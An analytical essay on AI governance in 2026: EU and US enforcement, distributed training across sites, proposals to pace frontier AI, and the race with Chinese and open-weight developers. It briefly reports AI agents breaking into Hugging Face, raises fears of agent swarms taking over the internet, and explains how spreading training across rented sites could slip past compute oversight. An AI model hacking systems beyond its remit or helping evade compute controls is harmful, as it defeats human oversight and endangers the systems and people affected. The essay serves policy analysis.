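The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A foreign developer of a model above the compute threshold must appoint a representative in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a real threat to Alibaba, which has customers and assets in Europe, but a weaker one to a start-up that earns little there and has already published its weights.

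The Commission would also have to establish that K3 is above the compute threshold, which depends on figures Moonshot has not published. Moonshot could refuse to provide them, but it would then risk losing European business customers who want to stay within the law.

The American states have less power. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company that can afford a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so the laws depend mostly on developers caring about their reputation and their American business. At the federal level, the November rule on remote access also abolished an earlier control on exporting model weights. The government had never enforced that control, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published ones.

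Thresholds and chip controls therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A chip supplier can refuse to sell to a foreign developer that would ignore a European fine, and a threshold can bind an American developer that export rules don't affect. Neither does much to restrain a Chinese developer that already has 20,000 GPUs and is willing to stay six months behind the leading labs.

### Training spread over many sites

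A developer might try to avoid rules aimed at large clusters by splitting training across several smaller sites. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips train a model together without exchanging updates after every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends only the net change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again. In DeepMind's experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less often than in standard training and produced a model about as good.

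The saving makes long-distance training feasible. A full update for a model the size of K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, is 5.6 terabytes, which takes seven and a half minutes to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, sending an update after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time, while sending one every 500 steps would add less than 5% to the training time. But DeepMind tested the method on small models, and results may get worse with more sites or larger models.

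The largest run over the public internet documented by the spring of 2026 was Covenant-72B, which volunteers and companies trained together without a central data centre. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest training run over the internet used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated total. The record rose eightfold in the sixteen months after INTELLECT-1, an open project that used about 6 × 10²² FLOP in November 2024. Frontier training compute grew at about the same rate, so training over the internet was not catching up.

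A more serious possibility is that a single company links several private sites, as Moonshot reportedly did for K3 and Microsoft intends to do. Twenty sites with 1,000 H100s each would draw 1.4 megawatts per site and look from the outside like any other small data centre, so an inspector searching for unusual power use would probably miss them.

The developer would still have to buy or rent 20,000 chips, though, and the November rule counts linked data centres together. A Chinese developer would have to divide 20,000 H100s among 27 data centres to keep each below 12 million TPP, and connecting them to train one model would put the whole group over the limit. But the rule applies only if the supplier knows what the chips are for, and a company that rents out 700 GPUs may not know that 26 others are doing the same for the same customer. To detect such a training run, or to check that developers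 are keeping to any agreed limit on the pace of training, governments would need records of who owns and rents advanced chips. After Huang's testimony, the American government still didn't know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

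## Proposals to slow the frontier, and the followers who may not slow

In the second half of 2026, people at the leading labs began asking for such a limit. They call it pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. A lab that slows its research gives up part of its lead, whereas restricting one model loses it some sales. Anyone who thinks 20,000 GPUs are enough to catch up will expect open-weight and Chinese developers to narrow the gap.

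### The letter of 28 July

The day after Moonshot released K3's weights, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole frontier, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

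Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that a little under half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, but SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. The letter sets no terms for open-weight or Chinese developers, but OpenAI said when it endorsed the letter that it hoped to develop the tools with other labs and the open-source community.

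Critics replied at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the companies could just stop. The usual answer is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown but each gains by carrying on while the others wait. A lab can still pause training briefly by itself, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

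### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how such systems go wrong.

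His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five principles:

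1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or an internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab.
4. A company that has trained a much more capable model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
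5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

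The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so an open-weight developer well behind it could carry on as before. One that caught up would have trouble with the fourth principle, because it could keep its own researchers from using a new model for 75 days but could not stop anyone else from using weights it had already published. It would probably have to withhold the weights until the 75 days were over.

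Closed models have a milder version of this problem. If a lab sold a model during its own wait, customers could use it for AI research before the lab's staff were allowed to. Those customers could include Chinese companies that bought accounts from resellers. Anthropic's halt to general releases avoids this for now, but a law would need to cover the developer's customers as well as its staff.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers in China, so Amodei relies on chip controls for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

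### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and independent board members oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

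Trump's AI "constitution" does not limit the pace of progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes terms under which signatories press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Amodei, who signed it, called it only a start.

Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open weights, made the same promises as the closed labs. One was to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. A developer cannot guarantee this for copies running on other people's machines. No Chinese company signed. Trump had just hosted Xi Jinping, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump then rejected calls for the two countries to work together on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

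| Proposal | What it would slow | Open-weight developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet; it requests tools for pacing | No terms | Part of a future international effort |
| Amodei's essays | Use of new models to build better ones, and work beyond set thresholds | Bound only at or near the frontier | Coordination if possible, and tighter chip controls |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Same promises as closed developers | None signed |

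### What a wait costs the leaders

Two of these waits could erase a four-month lead. Suppose the leaders are 122 days ahead and wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, after training each new model. In the worst case, they make no progress during the wait while their followers continue at full speed. The first wait then cuts the lead by about 60%, to 47 days, and the second puts the followers 28 days ahead.

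If the followers can advance only by learning from the leaders' releases, a 75-day delay to the leaders' next model also delays the followers' copy by 75 days, so the lead remains four months.

Real followers are somewhere between these two extremes, as the dispute over distillation showed. The leaders would not stop completely either, because the wait affects only the newest model. Both points fit into one formula:

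lead left = lead − number of waits × length of wait × share of progress lost × (1 − dependence)

The share of progress lost is how much the leaders slow down during a wait, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a complete stop). Dependence is the share of the followers' progress that comes from the leaders' releases.

| Followers | Leaders during a wait | Lead after one wait | Lead after two waits |
|---|---|---|---|
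| Independent | No progress | 47 days | None; followers 28 days ahead |
| Independent | Half speed | 85 days | 47 days |
| Half dependent | No progress | 85 days | 47 days |
| Half dependent | Half speed | 103 days | 85 days |
| Fully dependent | Either | 122 days | 122 days |

At METR's doubling rate, cutting the lead from four months to 47 days would let followers do tasks of about 20 hours, rather than 12.5, when the leaders can do 27. Each wait would use up a smaller share of a longer lead. In the worst case, a six-month lead would shrink by 41% after one wait and by 82% after two.

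The best estimate of how much progress the leaders would lose comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement. In the group's simulation, the wait then delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both results are medians of very wide distributions.

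If independent followers lost no time, a four-month lead would be half gone by the first of these milestones and almost or entirely gone by the second. The waits would erode the lead more slowly than this worst case suggests, because the leaders would keep working with their older models. But that continued work would also reduce the time gained for safety research.

The formula leaves out several things that could matter. The leaders could use a wait to buy chips and plan experiments, then make up some of the lost work afterwards. Followers would have longer to collect outputs from the newest public model before the next one replaced it. A follower that caught up would have nobody left to copy, so it might find taking the lead harder than closing the gap. A Chinese follower could overtake the leaders by ignoring the rules that slowed them, but an American one such as Amazon or Meta would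 come under the same rules as it approached the frontier.

Dependence is probably the most important number in the formula, and it is the least certain. *America First*, an essay from the MTS newsletter written just after the July letter, suggests that if Chinese open models mostly learn from American ones, the United States could slow the whole world without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and asks someone to measure how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. The essay also suggests that American labs could keep their lead by slowing only what they publish. But recursive self-improvement would then continue inside the labs, where Amodei most wants to slow it.

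### The objection that pacing gives away the lead

The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up the most common objection to a slowdown, which the administration has also made. The argument can also apply to open weights. If Moonshot or Z.ai used the slowdown to build and publish an equally strong model, the American labs would have given up revenue and influence for nothing.

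Amodei's first reply is that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and can preserve it by restricting chips. He says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In the worst case, a 75-day wait would use up between a fifth and two fifths of the lead over China. If tighter controls produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, the leaders could wait four to nine times before losing it. But these controls take time to work, and Chinese developers already have enough chips to stay within about half a year of the leaders.

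China could also agree to slow down. Mowshowitz's article on the July letter includes the suggestion that a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough to begin with, because most other countries would follow. Like an agreement to limit open models, the deal would work only if few organisations elsewhere can reach the frontier. Each government would also need a way to check the other's data centres, and the October report in The Star suggests that an early agreement is unlikely.

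The third reply is to slow only the most dangerous step, which is using a new model to make better models. Under the fourth principle, a lab would have to delay that step, but it could still sell the model, use it for safety research and train its successor with older tools. This sacrifices much less than a pause would, and it limits the part of the process that could accelerate beyond anyone's control.

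Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the objection. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and other factors also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that a country that built AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors would still control it. This is a fair question for Amodei, who fears both a Chinese lead and a loss of control, but it doesn't settle how much of a lead the United States should be willing to give up.

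Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revises the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level of ability, so six waits of 14 days would add only twelve weeks. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's delay in pretraining, if research continues meanwhile, puts off dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

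Six waits of 75 days would total about fifteen months, close to the year or two that Amodei says would help. In the worst case, that is longer than the American lead over China at the top of his range. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably requires China's agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and would resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

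His conclusion follows if safety needs that long. If a few months are enough to fix most of the problems, the United States could probably slow down for that long on its own. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, and much less about how fast the followers are.

### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the gap

All of this assumes that leaders and followers normally improve at the same rate, which may be changing. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found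 most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

Suppose a leader starts to progress twice as fast while a follower four months behind keeps its old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one, so the follower needs sixteen months to reach the leader's current level. But the lag most researchers measure, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, has only doubled to eight months. For the first four months, that lag doesn't change, because the follower is still reaching levels the leader passed before speeding up.

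The lags measured between July and October 2026 are therefore weak evidence about the recent acceleration. If it began around the summer, as Amodei thinks, it would start to show only in comparisons made near the end of the year.

If losing AI's help would at most return Anthropic to its old speed, METR's estimate implies that the company would lose no more than about half its progress during a wait. It would probably lose much less, since the rule would still allow older models. The rows of the table in which the leaders make no progress are therefore too pessimistic, at least for now.

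A follower, though, can use a leading lab's latest model without paying to develop the earlier ones. Suppose the lab trains a model, uses it to build a better one, and uses that to build a third, which it sells. A follower with access to the third model can use it to help build a fourth. The more of the research the models do, the more of the leader's advantage is contained in the product it sells. If the third model has open weights, nobody can revoke the follower's access.

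Leaders can respond by keeping their best models for internal use and selling weaker ones. They can also limit how much any customer uses a model, which matters because automated research takes many copies working at once. A follower could still steal the best model's weights, but it would need chips to run thousands of copies and more chips to test the ideas they produce. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July because it lacked computing power, so it could not have run a research effort on that scale.

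AI-assisted research will therefore probably widen the gap at first, if the leading labs keep their strongest models to themselves for a while and the follower's compute stays limited. Amodei's fourth principle would work against this because it forbids the internal use that would let the leaders pull away. He would give up some of the lead American labs already have and some of the extra lead that automation is expected to bring.

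### Whether open weights slow the frontier

Some people argue that open weights are a way to slow the frontier. Leading labs pay for each generation of models with revenue from the last one and money from investors who expect profits. If anyone can download an equally good model, many companies will offer to run it, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. The developer then has trouble recovering what it spent on research, so it can afford less research next time.

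If a frontier run costs $1.5 billion, as Matsuoka estimates, and the ratio of research compute to final runs matches OpenAI's in 2024, a lab would spend about $16 billion on research compute for each frontier model. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If open models lag by six months, the lab has about two quarters to earn this back before an open model of similar ability appears. A requirement to publish the weights immediately would eliminate that period.

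In *An open letter to Dario*, published the day Amodei's first essay appeared, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposed a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of Fable, and OpenAI those of Astra. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still get access to unreleased models.

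Gold believes that every other form of regulation ends up protecting the leading labs. He argues that only they understand the technology well enough to help write the rules, and that after each incident the government adds another rule and never removes one. Large companies can pay for the lawyers and compliance staff, but each new requirement makes it harder for others to catch up. His own rule is short and would hurt the leaders a great deal, so they'd have little selfish reason to lobby for it.

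A lab could avoid the rule by keeping its best model for internal use, or perhaps by selling it only to selected business customers, although Gold says nobody could dodge it. The lab would earn less but could still use the model to build a better one, which is the step Amodei most wants to slow. If the law applied only in the United States, Chinese developers would get the weights of every public American model on the day of its release. The frontier might move more slowly, but the followers would match it, and anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

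There is little sign so far that open models are depriving the leading labs of revenue or investment. The third quarter of 2026 was a reasonable test, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both came out during it and Chinese open models were already among the most used on OpenRouter. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% from the previous quarter. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their $83 offer price in late November, but a single dip could have many causes. They rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, so investors did not seem to think that modest pacing would hurt the company much.

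The leaders might have grown even faster without open competitors. One way to test this would be to see whether a leading lab cuts its prices soon after an open model matches one of its products, and then spends less on research. Falling AI prices alone would not prove that open models hold the leaders back, because better algorithms and chips also make a given level of ability cheaper.

Competition could also speed up progress at the frontier. A lab whose advantage lasts only six months has a strong reason to release its next model within that time. Cheap open models also increase demand for chips, which helps Nvidia and its suppliers expand production for everyone, including the leading labs. On the evidence so far, open weights have limited how long a lab can charge a premium for a given model, but they have not noticeably reduced how much money it can raise for the next one.
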